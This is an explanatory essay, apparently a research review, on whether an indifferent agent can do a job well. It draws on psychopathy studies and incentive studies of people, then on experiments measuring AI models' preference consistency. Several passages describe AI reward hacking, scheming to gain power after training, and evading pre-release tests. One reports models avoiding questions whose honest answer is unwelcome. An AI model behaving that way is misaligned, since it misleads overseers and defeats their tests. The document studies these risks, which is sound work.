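The American psychiatrist Hervey Cleckley gave the classic description of psychopathy in *The Mask of Sanity* (1941), which consists largely of case reports. One patient, whom he called Tom, was a healthy, well-spoken man of 21 whom the police had locked up fifty or sixty times. Cleckley's patients seemed intelligent and had no delusions, and many could say sensibly what a person should do in a hypothetical situation. But in their own lives they lied for no benefit, committed crimes for trivial gains and didn't learn from the consequences. His list of typical features includes poor judgment and a failure to follow any life plan.

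Tom may not be typical of uncaring people. If he were, a hospital would have good reason to expect an uncaring agent to be erratic, but a psychiatrist mostly meets people whose lives have gone wrong. Cleckley thought that others had a milder form of the same disorder and kept up a successful front. His examples included a businessman, a scientist and a physician.

Modern diagnosis further weakens Railton's appeal to the poor planning of psychopaths, because impulsive behaviour is part of the definition. The psychologist James Blair explains that the Psychopathy Checklist-Revised, which clinicians often use, has two parts. One covers callousness and a diminished capacity for guilt, empathy and remorse. The other covers impulsiveness, poor control of behaviour and criminal activity. Someone who cares about nobody but plans carefully and stays out of trouble will therefore score lower than someone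 who is both callous and reckless. If high scorers plan badly, their callousness may have nothing to do with it.

### Telling moral rules from conventional ones

Children as young as three say that talking in class is fine if the teacher allows it, but that hitting another child is wrong whatever the teacher says. In *A Cognitive Developmental Approach to Morality* (1995), Blair tested whether psychopaths draw the same distinction. He compared ten psychopaths with ten other offenders in British secure hospitals. The psychopaths failed to separate the two kinds of rule, and when they explained why an act was wrong, they mentioned the victim's welfare less often than the other offenders did.

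The psychopathic offenders in Blair's study made the opposite mistake from the one he had expected, treating even classroom rules as binding whatever anyone in authority said. Blair suggested that they wanted to look reformed to win early release. If so, they chose their answers to impress whoever was assessing them, and those answers are poor evidence of what they knew.

Aharoni, Sinnott-Armstrong and Kiehl (2012), in *Can psychopathic offenders discern moral wrongs?*, tried to remove the incentive for prisoners to make a good impression by condemning everything. They told 109 prisoners with varying degrees of psychopathy that exactly half of the acts on a list were wrong regardless of the rules, and asked them to sort the list. Total psychopathy scores did not predict how well the prisoners did, and the researchers concluded that there was not enough evidence to say that psychopaths can't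 know what is morally wrong.

Levy (2013), in *Psychopaths and blame*, objects that the new format also changed the question. Blair had asked the offenders for their own opinions, whereas Aharoni and colleagues asked them what normal people would think. An anthropologist can predict a community's moral verdicts without sharing any of them. Levy notes that intelligence explained 54% of the variation in the prisoners' answers, as one would expect if the task required spotting patterns in how others talk. Prisoners who scored high on the emotional part of the checklist also did somewhat worse. Levy concludes that psychopaths may be amoralists who can draw the distinction without accepting the reasons behind it.

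If anything, his objection makes the experiment more relevant to AI. A score-modeller needs to predict other people's verdicts, and prisoners with high overall psychopathy scores could still do that.

Larger reviews have found only slight differences in moral judgment linked to psychopathy. Marshall, Watts and Lilienfeld (2016), in *Do Psychopathic Individuals Possess a Misaligned Moral Compass?*, combined 23 studies with 4,376 participants. Psychopathy had a correlation of 0.16 with unusual decisions in moral dilemmas and 0.10 with less developed moral reasoning, so it accounted for about 2.6% and 1% of the variation, respectively. Even the larger figure is hard to interpret as a defect, because the "unusual" decision is to sacrifice one person to save several, which many moral philosophers consider right.

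How researchers word the question also matters. In *High levels of psychopathic traits alters moral choice but not moral judgment*, Tassy, Deruelle and colleagues (2013) asked French students whether an act was acceptable and whether they would do it. Students with strong psychopathic traits differed from the others only on whether they would do it. But *Beyond Trolleyology* (2024) describes an experiment that compared American online workers' own standards with their beliefs about what society accepts. The experiment found that both played a part in the link between psychopathy and unusual answers.

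The result hardest to reconcile with the view that psychopaths' understanding is intact comes from a logic puzzle. Participants choose which cards to turn over to check whether someone has broken a rule. *Psychopaths Are Impaired in Social Exchange and Precautionary Reasoning* reports that imprisoned psychopaths did worse than matched prisoners when the rule concerned cheating or taking precautions, although their general intelligence was normal. This gives some support to Railton's idea that concern and competence have a common root. A checker with the same weakness would be bad at noticing danger as well as unmoved by it. But the experiment can't show whether the lack of concern or the poor reasoning came first, since people who have never cared about cheating or danger may have had less practice looking for them.

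### Empathy or respect for reasons

In *Autism, Empathy and Moral Agency* (2002), the philosopher Jeanette Kennett compared psychopaths with autistic people to ask what psychopaths lack. Autistic people often find it hard to tell what others think and feel, yet many care a great deal about doing right. They may work out explicitly what a situation requires and hold themselves to rules that others apply by instinct. Kennett argued that if moral agency depended on empathy, autistic people should have the same moral failings as psychopaths. She concluded that moral concern rests on a readiness to be guided by reasons, which is closer to Kant's view than to Hume's.

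Her account would also explain why Cleckley's patients treated themselves so badly. A person who doesn't see future interests as a reason to act now will neglect their own future as well as other people's.

The comparison works only if autistic people and psychopaths lack the same kind of empathy, and they may not. Blair (2005) distinguishes cognitive empathy, which is working out what someone else thinks or feels, from emotional empathy, which is responding to it with feeling. He argues that autistic people have difficulty with the cognitive kind but less clearly with the emotional kind, while psychopaths can read other people but are less affected by their distress. On this evidence, emotional empathy could still explain the conscientiousness that Kennett attributed to reasons. Her case also draws on clinical descriptions and autobiographies, which can show that some autistic people are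 deeply conscientious but not what makes them so.

For the hospital, Blair's version of the contrast is more useful. Reading people is a form of modelling, and psychopaths seem to show that a person can do it well and remain unmoved. An autistic person who cares about others but misses their signals is more like a committed checker with an incomplete model. Telling such a checker what it has missed would help, but giving an indifferent expert the same information wouldn't.

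### Patients who knew the better deck

Damage to the ventromedial prefrontal cortex, a region low in the front of the brain, can lead people to make terrible decisions in daily life even though their intelligence and memory are average. Antoine Bechara, Antonio Damasio and their colleagues at the University of Iowa designed a card game to reveal this problem. Players start with $2,000 in play money and draw 100 cards from four decks. Every card from decks A and B pays $100, and every card from C and D pays $50. Some cards also carry a loss, and over ten cards these losses add up to $1,250 in A or B but only $250 in C or D. Drawing ten cards from A or B therefore loses $250 overall, while drawing ten from C or D gains $250. *Is deck C an advantageous deck in the Iowa Gambling Task?* recounts that healthy players gradually moved to C and D, while the patients continued to prefer A and B.

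In *Deciding Advantageously Before Knowing the Advantageous Strategy*, Bechara, Damasio and colleagues (1997) stopped the game at intervals to ask players what they had worked out, and measured how much players' skin sweated before each choice. The ten healthy players began to avoid the bad decks, and to sweat when about to draw from them, before they could explain why. None of the six patients showed this anticipatory sweating. Three of them eventually identified the good and bad decks correctly but still chose badly.

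Damasio explained this with the somatic marker hypothesis. When a choice turns out badly, the brain stores a link between that kind of situation and the bodily feeling that followed. The feeling, or a trace of it, returns in similar situations and steers the person away from that choice. Patients who can't form these links know the facts but lack the feeling that would steer them.

Tiago Maia and James McClelland disputed the part about healthy players in *A Reexamination of the Evidence for the Somatic Marker Hypothesis* (2004). They repeated the game with 20 healthy people and asked much more detailed questions. Players who chose well could nearly always say which decks were better, and many knew this before they acted on it. The original questions had apparently been too vague to bring out what people knew. Bechara and colleagues replied in 2005 that their hypothesis had never required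 the feelings to be unconscious, and that the patients who chose badly despite knowing which decks were better still needed explaining. *Reanalyzing the Maia and McClelland (2004) Empirical Data* (Chiu, Huang and colleagues, 2022) revisits this exchange.

Later experiments also cast doubt on the role of bodily signals. In *Learning on the IGT follows emergence of knowledge but not differential somatic activity*, Fernie and Tunney (2013) questioned players every ten cards and recorded how much their skin sweated. Players did well, and most had partial knowledge from about the twentieth card, but their skin responses never differed between good and bad decks. *Testing the somatic marker hypothesis in decisions-from-experience with non-stationary outcome probabilities* (2023) reports that the hypothesis also failed several tests in a different game, in which the odds changed over time.

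There is also a more ordinary explanation of the patients' choices. Deck B pays $100 a card and has no losses until the ninth card, which loses $1,250. Players therefore learn to like the bad decks and must then unlearn that preference. In *Different Underlying Impairments in Decision-making*, Lesley Fellows and Martha Farah (2005) rearranged the cards so that the losses came early, and patients with ventromedial damage then did about as well as healthy people. The patients may struggle to abandon a choice that used to pay, which would make them less like the indifferent expert and more like a pattern-follower in a ward that has changed.

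If so, the three patients who could name the good decks are still interesting, because knowing this did not break their habit. But there were only three of them, and the play money they were losing was their own. The experiment tests whether people act on what they know about their own interests, not whether they care about anyone else.

### From injured people to machines

The gambling game gives a reason not to apply these findings to AI. A short program could draw ten cards from each deck, which would leave it even, and then take the other 60 from C and D. It would finish $1,500 ahead without any feelings about the cards. People may need emotion to turn knowledge into action, but a machine can use a different mechanism. The patients' failures do suggest that some mechanism is needed, because an agent can correctly describe the better option and still not choose it.

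Human deficits also tend to occur together. Psychopathy combines callousness with impulsiveness, and a brain injury rarely affects only one function. Researchers cannot take a healthy adult and remove only their concern for others. They may be able to get closer to this with an AI system, by training two otherwise similar models differently or by altering a model's internal representations.

People also have needs of their own. When one of Cleckley's patients walked away from a job, it was usually because he wanted a drink, some excitement or a rest. An AI system that checks prescriptions doesn't have those needs, so even if it doesn't care about patients, it won't necessarily be distracted by other desires. In this respect, the human cases seem too pessimistic as a guide to machines. They could also be too optimistic, because even a callous employee fears prison and has some idea of what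 other people will tolerate. An AI system might lack those restraints, or have goals from its training that no human has.

Studies of psychopaths suggest that some people are much like the amoralist, in that they know a good deal about what others consider wrong but are little moved by it.

### The price of being late

Most employees and customers aren't psychopaths, so studies of institutions can test how incentives affect people with ordinary motives. The best-known example is *A Fine is a Price* (Gneezy and Rustichini, 2000), a study of ten private day-care centres in Haifa, where a teacher had to stay behind whenever parents came late. The researchers counted late arrivals for four weeks. Six randomly chosen centres then introduced a fine of 10 shekels (about $2.70) for parents who came at least ten minutes late. After twelve weeks, those centres dropped the fine without explanation.

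| Average late arrivals per centre per week | Before the fine (weeks 1–4) | During the fine (weeks 5–16) | After the fine (weeks 17–20) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six centres with a fine | 8.0 | 16.4 | 18.7 |
| Four centres without one | 10.0 | 9.2 | 8.3 |

After parents were charged for lateness, the share of late pick-ups rose from roughly one in twenty to one in nine, so most parents still came on time. The share stayed high after the charge was removed.

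Gneezy and Rustichini offer two explanations for the parents' behaviour in this study, and say their data can't rule out either. In the first, parents had seen the extra care as a kindness they shouldn't abuse, and after the fine they saw it as a service they could buy. People often retell the study as proof of this explanation, saying that the fine destroyed the parents' consideration for the teachers. In the second, the parents are entirely selfish throughout. Before the fine, they held back because they didn't know what the centre might do to a parent who was late too often. They learned from the fine that the worst penalty was 10 shekels, and they still knew this after the fine was removed.

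The two accounts have very different implications for the question of stake. If the first is right, a measured penalty displaced a motive that had helped keep parents punctual. If the second is right, parents who cared only about the penalty were fairly punctual while it was vague, and the mistake was to make it precise. A hospital that docks a checker one point for each missed danger could make the same mistake, because the checker would know exactly what the penalty for a miss is.

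After economists had questioned the original study, Gneezy and Rustichini (2005) found the same pattern in a follow-up at ten centres over 18 weeks, *The Second Day-Care Center Study*. This time they recorded each family separately. Lateness rose most among the families who had already been late most often, which fits families selfishly testing the limits at least as well as a general loss of goodwill.

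The effect doesn't always occur. When a French city began to fine late parents, lateness did not rise in the same way. The city had consulted parents and explained that lateness was hard on the staff. It set the fine according to income and the length of the delay, and could exclude a child as a last resort. Since these measures both appealed to parents' consideration and made the threat more serious, this case doesn't settle which explanation is right either.

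Gneezy and Rustichini's experiment with an intelligence test points towards the first explanation. They paid everyone 60 shekels to take part, and promised some people a further 0.1 shekels for each correct answer. This group did worse than people who were offered nothing extra. There was no hidden penalty that people could have learned about from the tiny payment, so the payment seems to have changed how they thought about the task.

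### Altered answer sheets

Starting in 1996, the Chicago public schools attached consequences to a multiple-choice test. Officials could put a school on probation, and eventually replace its staff, if fewer than 15% of its pupils reached the national norm in reading. Pupils in certain grades had to repeat the year if they scored too low.

Jacob and Levitt (2003), in *Rotten Apples*, looked for teachers and administrators who had changed pupils' test answers. They had every answer that pupils in the relevant grades gave between 1993 and 2000. Their method flagged a class if its scores jumped one year and fell back the next and its answer sheets contained improbable patterns, such as weak pupils giving the same run of correct answers to hard questions. Either sign can appear without cheating, but the two rarely occur together by chance. They estimated that serious cheating occurred in at least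 4% to 5% of classrooms each year.

In 2002 the school system let them check the method by retesting more than 100 classrooms under supervision. The suspect classes had gained an average of 28.8 points in reading since the year before, about twice the normal gain of 14.3. On the retest a few weeks later, that gain shrank to 12.6. In classes with large gains but no suspicious answers, the gain went from 20.6 to 21.1. The retest is unusually strong evidence for a study of concealed behaviour, because the suspect classes lost their advantage once nobody could tamper with the answer sheets.

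Teachers also responded to incentives when they cheated. After 1996, cheating rose sharply in classes with low scores, where schools risked probation and pupils risked repeating a year, but it didn't rise in average or better classes. It was about 65% less common in classes that combined two grades, where cheating would have meant working with two different tests, and about 50% more common where teachers supervised their own pupils. Holmstrom and Milgrom's multitask model predicts that employees will neglect what nobody measures, but these teachers went further and falsified the measurement.

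The teachers who cheated were not necessarily the ones who didn't care. Jacob and Levitt note that the rule about repeating a year directly affected pupils but not teachers' pay. A teacher who altered an answer sheet to spare a struggling child from repeating a year might have cared about that child very much, while defeating the purpose of the test. The teachers in the other classrooms were not necessarily committed, since some had nothing to gain from cheating and others may have cheated undetected. When Jacob and Levitt simulated cheating by correcting six answers for half of a class, their method detected it less than 60% of the time. The study shows that stronger incentives produced more cheating where there was something to gain from it, but it doesn't show why the other teachers stayed honest.

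### Working to rule

Employees who want to put pressure on an employer without striking sometimes work to rule, which means doing exactly what the rules require and nothing more. In *Seeing Like a State* (1998), James C. Scott describes how Parisian taxi drivers with a grievance against the authorities would all obey every article of the traffic code, bringing the city's traffic to a halt. He argues that any formal organisation depends on informal practices that its rules don't contain and couldn't fully describe.

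In 1972, British railway workers in a pay dispute disrupted train services by following their rule book to the letter. In *Secretary of State for Employment v ASLEF (No 2)*, the Court of Appeal held that this was a breach of contract. Lord Denning reasoned that a worker who sets out with others to disrupt the employer's business breaks the contract, even if each act would be harmless in itself. Lord Justice Buckley found an implied duty to serve the employer faithfully. To explain what the workers owed, the court had to consider their aim in following the rules as well as the rules themselves.

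Milder losses of goodwill can also harm performance. In New Jersey, arbitrators settle some police pay disputes by choosing between the union's final offer and the employer's. Alexandre Mas found in *Pay, Reference Points, and Police Performance* (2006) that in the months after police lost, they made fewer arrests and reported crime rose, relative to places where they won. The officers' legal duties were the same either way. Arbitrators' decisions may depend on local conditions, so this is weaker evidence than a randomized experiment, but unlike stories about work-to-rule, it includes a comparison group.

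These cases are good evidence that written rules leave a great deal out. They are weaker evidence about indifference, because people who work to rule are trying to cause trouble. The taxi drivers understood how traffic normally flows and used that knowledge to stop it. An indifferent employee has no such aim and might fill the gaps in the rules because the boss would like it. A prescription checker that didn't care about the patient could likewise respond to a danger missing from the hospital's list, if it were willing to do what the hospital would want. Its reliability would then depend on whether the hospital's wishes were good and whether it could work them out.

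## Measurements of consistency in AI models

A hospital needs to know whether a prescription checker's choices are consistent before it asks why the checker protects patients. A checker that ranked the same dangers differently from one hour to the next would be unreliable whatever its motive. Since 2025, several groups of researchers have measured how consistent language models' choices are, and their results depend a good deal on the method they used.

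### Fitting a utility function

In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) wrote 500 short descriptions of possible events, such as receiving a pet parrot or AI systems gaining the legal right to own property. They showed each of 23 models two descriptions at a time and asked which it preferred, allowing only "A" or "B" as an answer. They repeated each question with the options in both orders, because models often favour whichever comes first, and recorded how often the model chose each event.

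They then looked for a set of utilities that would explain the choices. In the Thurstonian model they used, the utility of an event varies at random around an average μ, with variance σ². The probability that the AI prefers x to y is then

P(x ≻ y) = Φ((μₓ − μᵧ) / √(σₓ² + σᵧ²)),

where Φ gives the share of a standard bell curve that lies below a value. If x averages 2, y averages 1 and each has a variance of 0.5, the AI should choose x about 84% of the time. A program finds the averages and variances that best match the recorded choices, and Mazeika and colleagues checked them against choices they had held back.

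The fit improved as models grew. In the largest models, fewer than 1% of sampled triples of events formed a cycle, in which A is preferred to B, B to C, and C to A. Choosing at random between each pair would produce cycles in a quarter of triples. Larger models also valued a gamble at close to the average utility of its outcomes, roughly as von Neumann and Morgenstern's conditions require. When asked open questions, such as which painting to save from a museum fire, the largest models named the option with the highest fitted utility more than 60% of the time.

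Mazeika and colleagues concluded that value systems had emerged in these models, and some of the values were alarming. GPT-4o, an OpenAI model released in 2024, appeared to value one Japanese life about as much as ten American lives.

### When the wording changes the answer

Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Randomness, Not Representation*, suspected that the forced choice had produced this ranking of lives. They gave GPT-4o pairs drawn from the same 11 countries, but let it answer on a five-point scale with "No preference" in the middle. It chose "No preference" for every pair. When they removed that option, a ranking of countries reappeared.

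Khan and colleagues retested only the countries, not the 500 events, so their result undermines the claim about lives more than the claim about consistency. It also doesn't show why GPT-4o gave the neutral answer. The model may have been applying a principle that all lives count equally, or it may have learned in training that people approve of that answer.

The other experiments are harder to dismiss. Five leading models of the time answered questions from international opinion surveys. Reversing the order of the answer options, or asking for an option's number instead of its wording, often shifted a model's responses by more than the standard deviation between countries.

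Mazeika and colleagues dealt with order effects by averaging over both orders. *Do large language models rank moral values?* (Wasson, Song and colleagues, November 2026) showed that averaging can itself create an appearance of consistency. Wasson and colleagues gave five models, including GPT-5.2, pairs of short stories in which someone violated different moral principles, such as loyalty or care for others, and asked which violation was worse. They used six levels of severity and presented the stories in both orders, which gave 60 sets of choices across the five models. Only 36 sets fitted a single ranking of the principles, even though a model could depart from the ranking in up to half of its choices on any pair of principles. When at least 90% of choices had to follow the ranking, 8 sets fitted. In 26 of the 30 combinations of model and severity, swapping the two stories changed the ranking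 or whether there was one at all.

When Wasson and colleagues averaged each model's choices, four of the five models had a consistent ranking. These rankings closely resembled one another but matched none of the separate sets. Averaging is a reasonable way to detect a weak tendency beneath strong order effects, so the rankings may describe something real. However, a patient depends on a single answer, not the average of twelve. Wasson and colleagues also had the models answer immediately, without written reasoning, and models that reason first may do better.

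### Newer models and harder tests

In *Incoherent Values?*, Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar (2026) tested whether models' preferences carry over to new cases. They took events from Mazeika and colleagues' list and wrote three weaker and three stronger versions of each, producing 100 seven-step "ladders". If a model prefers a modest gain in personal freedom to some other event, it should also prefer a large gain to that event. The researchers compared every step with 30 other events, using 16 model configurations, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6.

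In results reported in June 2026, an average of 59.5% of comparisons showed a model's preference for the ladder event never falling as the event improved. The highest figure was 80.1%, for Opus 4.6 with reasoning off. When models compared two steps of the same ladder directly, they chose the better one 97.3% of the time. Larger models were not reliably more consistent. With reasoning on, GPT-5.4 Mini scored 74.3% and the full-sized GPT-5.4 scored 58.6%. Reasoning raised the scores of all three sizes of GPT-5.4 but lowered GLM-4.5's score from 79.5% to 70.7%.

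The test is strict in that a single small dip fails the whole comparison, and most of the curves did rise overall. But it is also too easy to pass by ignoring the improvements, since a model that always chose the other event would have a preference that never fell. This makes the good result for Opus 4.6 harder to interpret, because its average curve was nearly flat.

Wang, Lobanova and colleagues (2026), in *AI Revealed Preferences*, made 20 models carry out the tasks they chose. In results from August 2026, more capable models had fewer cycles when choosing which of two questions to answer (a correlation of −0.67). Leaving out six models that strongly favoured one position weakened the correlation only to −0.60. In choices between occupational tasks, the same kind of exclusion left a correlation of −0.25, too weak to distinguish from chance. Mazeika and colleagues' finding therefore holds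 up for choices between questions but remains uncertain for choices between occupational tasks.

Some of these steady preferences conflicted with the models' job. All 20 models tended to avoid questions whose honest answer would be unwelcome. The estimated effect is equivalent to choosing such a question over an otherwise similar one about one time in seven. A prescription checker with the same aversion might consistently avoid telling a senior doctor about a mistake.

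Inconsistent choices can also have a structure. In *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (September 2026), Chawla, Thompson and Young asked seven models to compare jokes, city populations, radioactive isotopes and the victims of imaginary car accidents. One model would sacrifice a male athlete rather than a male executive, and the executive rather than an old woman, but strongly preferred to sacrifice the old woman rather than the athlete. Random noise around a single ranking couldn't explain how often such cycles occurred, and a mixture of several consistent rankings often predicted the choices better than a single ranking with noise.

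The mixture could reflect conflicting tendencies in the models' training text, but several rankings do not necessarily mean several sets of values. A small model, OLMo 3, needed the equivalent of nearly five rankings of cities by population, although only one such ranking is correct.

Models can also be inconsistent when asked for numbers. *LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent*, also from August 2026, reports that six models gave answers to different kinds of numerical question that did not fit one set of dollar values. The discrepancies were sometimes large enough to reverse which of two offers a model preferred.

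### Repeated mistakes and scattered ones

Preferences between parrots and property rights have no correct answer. Where a task does have one, researchers can measure whether a model makes the same mistake each time. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, usually gave a model each task at least 30 times and split its error into two parts:

error = bias² + variance

Bias is the distance between the model's average answer and the right one. Variance is how widely the answers scatter around their average. Hägele and colleagues define incoherence as variance divided by total error, so it is 0 if the model always makes the same mistake and 1 if its mistakes cancel out on average.

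Suppose the right dose of a drug is 10 mg, and three checkers each recommend a dose four times.

| | Doses recommended (mg) | Bias² | Variance | Error | Incoherence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old checker | 11, 15, 11, 15 | 9 | 4 | 13 | 31% |
| Improved checker | 9, 13, 9, 13 | 1 | 4 | 5 | 80% |
| Steady checker | 14, 14, 14, 14 | 16 | 0 | 16 | 0% |

The improved checker has less bias than the old one and the same variance. Its errors are therefore much smaller, but its incoherence is more than twice as high. The steady checker gives the worst advice even though its incoherence is zero.

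Hägele and colleagues published their results in January 2026. They tested models from 2025, such as Claude Sonnet 4 and o4-mini, using versions of the formula suited to multiple-choice questions and programming tasks. Incoherence was higher on tasks where models reasoned for longer or took more actions. Within the Qwen3 family, larger models made fewer errors on questions of every difficulty. They were also less incoherent on easy questions but tended to be more incoherent on the hardest ones, though this trend was noisy. In a separate experiment, the researchers trained models of different sizes to imitate a program that searches for the minimum of a mathematical function. Larger models reduced bias much faster than variance, which suggests that they learned what to aim for sooner than they learned to pursue it steadily.

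Combining several answers to the same question reduced variance without changing bias. In the example, this would bring the improved checker close to 11 mg but leave the steady checker at 14 mg. Combining answers is less useful for an agent whose actions can't be undone.

In a summary published that February, Hägele and colleagues wrote that failures become "increasingly dominated by incoherence rather than systematic misalignment" as tasks get harder and reasoning gets longer. *Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case*, an online critique, objects that this wording shifts from the technical meaning of "incoherence" to the ordinary one. The objection is sound, since the improved checker above is more incoherent than the old one in the technical sense but no more erratic. *The hot mess paper conflates three distinct failure modes* accepts the finding but argues that the measure combines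 failures with different causes and remedies.

*Another short critique of the Anthropic hot mess paper* also disputes the effect of longer reasoning. It argues that the experiments don't settle the paper's conclusion, because the main comparison sorts questions by how long models reasoned about them. Harder questions tend to take longer, as Hägele and colleagues acknowledge, so they also compared longer and shorter attempts at the same question. The longer attempts were more incoherent, though about equally accurate. But when they gave models a larger reasoning budget, incoherence fell slightly in every model except Sonnet 4. Long reasoning is probably more often a sign that a model is having difficulty than the cause of its incoherence.

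Hägele and colleagues believe that their tasks had well-specified objectives, and they worry that bias will come to dominate as models improve where an objective is badly specified. This qualification is the most important one for a hospital, because a hospital that rewards only confirmed interaction warnings has specified its objective badly. These results therefore give it no reason to expect scattered mistakes instead of a steady neglect of patients with failing kidneys. The measure also depends on the chosen target. In the programming tasks, the target was to pass every test, so an agent that passed them by exploiting a flaw would have counted as making no error.

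### What consistent choices leave unknown

Consistent choices can at least show what an agent acts as if it values. Suppose a model diagnoses a disease whenever it puts the probability above 10%. If it is minimising expected cost, it is treating a missed case as nine times as bad as a false alarm, because at 10% the expected costs of diagnosing and not diagnosing are equal. *Can Revealed Preferences Clarify LLM Alignment and Steering?* (Yamin, Tang and colleagues, May 2026) applied this reasoning to four medical problems in which models could also defer a decision. The models, which included GPT-5, were substantially but imperfectly consistent. All of them struggled to describe the costs that explained their decisions, or to adopt different costs on request.

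The importance a checker appears to give each type of error still doesn't reveal its motive. A committed checker would treat a missed danger as far worse than a false alarm, but so would a score-modeller if the hospital deducted enough points for misses.

Zhou and Ackerman (2026), in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, tested more directly whether consistent preferences motivate anything. They fitted utilities to the choices of seven models and correctly predicted 94.4% of held-out choices. They then gave the models writing and translation tasks, presented as competitions in which a sponsor would fund an outcome the model had ranked either high or low if its entry won. A panel of other models, unaware of the prizes, preferred the work done for the high-ranked outcome 51.2% of the time, which is indistinguishable from chance.

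The panel could detect differences in effort, because 76.8% of the time it preferred the work of models that Zhou and Ackerman had urged to do well. The prize could matter too, since work that would fund something harmful won only 40.5% of comparisons with work that had no sponsor. So although the models' rankings were consistent and predictable, they didn't act as incentives in these tasks. *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models*, from October 2026, describes a related gap in games, where preferences fitted to models' answers mispredicted the models' choices, most consistently about how much money they would take for themselves.

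Zhou and Ackerman's result doesn't show that the models had no stake in the work itself. A nurse may prefer one charity to another and still do her job equally well whichever benefits, and hospitals would want the same consistency from a checker.

A hospital can learn something more practical by repeating a task many times, but this doesn't show whether the model has a stake in the task's purpose either. In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (February 2026), Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues tested 15 models and found that large gains in capability had brought only small gains in reliability. One of their measures gives each task a consistency score of (2p − 1)², where p is the share of attempts that succeed. The score is 0 if half the attempts succeed, and 1 if they all succeed or all fail.

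Suppose a score-modeller never warns about failing kidneys because the hospital gives no credit for it, while a committed but erratic checker warns 90% of the time. If a warning counts as success, the score-modeller gets a perfect 1 for consistency and the checker gets 0.64. Rabanser and colleagues measure accuracy separately from consistency, which would reveal the difference, but only if the hospital counted kidney warnings as successes.

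## Experiments on whether models follow the grader or the purpose

A checker that chooses consistently could be working for confirmations, for patients or out of habit. To learn more about models' motives, researchers have tried to work out what training on a score tends to strengthen. They have also changed what models believe about their graders to see whether the models behave differently.

### Motives that earn full marks

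Mallen and Shlegeris (2025), in *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations*, assume that training strengthens whatever in a model leads to high-scoring actions. They predict which motivations will gain influence by asking what each one would lead the model to do during training and how well those actions would score. By "motivation" they mean only a tendency to favour actions that the model expects to have a certain result, so it need not be a feeling or a long-term plan.

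Their main example is an agent that writes code and earns reward for passing tests and for pleasing a reward model. Three kinds of motivation would fit this training equally well:

- Reward-seeking: the model wants the reward itself, or something that almost directly produces it.
- Scheming: the model wants something it can get only by having influence after training, such as lasting power, so it earns high rewards as a means to that end.
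- A patchwork, which they call a "kludge": the model has many narrower motivations, each active in some situations, which together earn the highest reward.

These motivations would lead to different behavior after training. Mallen and Shlegeris expect a reward-seeker to keep following whatever incentives it finds, and a schemer to try to gain power. A patchwork might carry on as before or do something strange, depending on what it consists of. In the hospital example, the score-modeller is a reward-seeker and the pattern-follower is a patchwork.

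The committed checker fits the training equally well only if the score matches the purpose exactly. If the hospital gives credit only for interaction warnings, the checker loses points whenever it spends time on patients with failing kidneys, and training will work against the concern that led it to look at those patients.

Training may still not eliminate the concern. Mallen and Shlegeris think that many current models finish training without learning reward hacks that would have earned reward, because they never tried them. A model's starting point also affects which motivations it acquires. It has already learned to imitate human writing, and its developers may have described the intended motive so clearly that it is easy to acquire. Other considerations favour motivations that are simple, quick, or of a kind that comes in many varieties. Nobody has measured how strong these influences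 are, so the behavioural selection model gives a useful list of possibilities but not how likely each one is.

Developers also test models before release, and the results affect which ones they release. They can offer a model a high reward for doing something plainly harmful, and a model that openly seeks reward will accept. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* (2026) argues that an idealised reward-seeker would therefore probably be noticeable at first. A model that wanted to be deployed, regardless of its reward, would pose a different risk because it would have a reason to decline the offer.

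### Turner's case for habits

In *Reward is not the optimization target*, the AI researcher Alex Turner (2022) had argued against expecting reward-seekers at all. He imagines a person training a robot to put rubbish in a bin by pressing a button each time it succeeds. Each press strengthens the computations that led to the success, such as recognising rubbish and reaching for it. If the robot wasn't thinking about the button, the press doesn't strengthen any thoughts about it.

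If the robot later discovers what the button does, Turner thinks this knowledge alone would give it no reason to press the button. Its training has made it collect rubbish, and pressing the button would gradually train it to press the button instead, leaving the rubbish uncollected.

Turner argues that training can select for high reward without producing agents that want high reward, just as evolution selected for passing on genes without producing creatures whose goal is to pass on genes. Selecting for reward selects equally strongly for anything that always accompanies it. If an agent gets its reward exactly when it reaches a red object, training favours agents that seek red objects as much as agents that seek reward.

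This is close to what Mallen and Shlegeris say about motivations that fit training equally well. The disagreement is about which of those motivations training is likely to produce. Turner allowed that if an agent trains on many different tasks, thoughts about reward might gain strength from all of them, while each task-specific skill gains strength only from its own. Turner also hadn't analysed what happens when reinforcement learning starts from a language model. Leading AI systems now start as language models and train on many tasks. A language model has learned about exams, graders and reinforcement learning before it receives any reward, so it already has thoughts about graders that training could strengthen.

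Behavior that doesn't depend on what the agent believes about a grader also has limits, as a small simulation illustrates. *Integrating Reason-Based Moral Decision-Making in the Reinforcement Learning Architecture* (Dargasz, 2025) describes an agent that has to deliver a package across a narrow bridge. It may knock people off the bridge as it passes, and anyone in the water will soon drown unless the agent rescues them. A reward for delivering the package covers neither danger, so Dargasz gave the agent a separate set of moral rules, which it builds up from a judge's corrections.

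In Dargasz's illustration, an agent that has learned only not to push people off the bridge ignores a drowning person and continues its delivery, because it has no rule requiring it to rescue anyone. It learns of that duty only when the judge corrects it. In the first experiments, a prototype learned its duties from such corrections and acted on them. But the judge was itself a program with fixed rules, so it could teach only the duties that Dargasz had written into it. If those rules rank rescue first, the agent may push one person off the bridge to reach another who is drowning.

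### Why varied training might matter

An online essay, *Physics of RL* (2026), turns Turner's first opening into a mathematical toy model. It divides a model's attempts at a task into those that involve reasoning about reward and those that don't. The expected reward is then

p × R + (1 − p) × L

where p is the share of attempts that involve reward-seeking, R is the average reward those attempts earn, and L is the average reward of the others. The essay calls R the skill of reward-seeking and L local skill, meaning know-how that belongs to the task. Training can raise the total by increasing any of the three.

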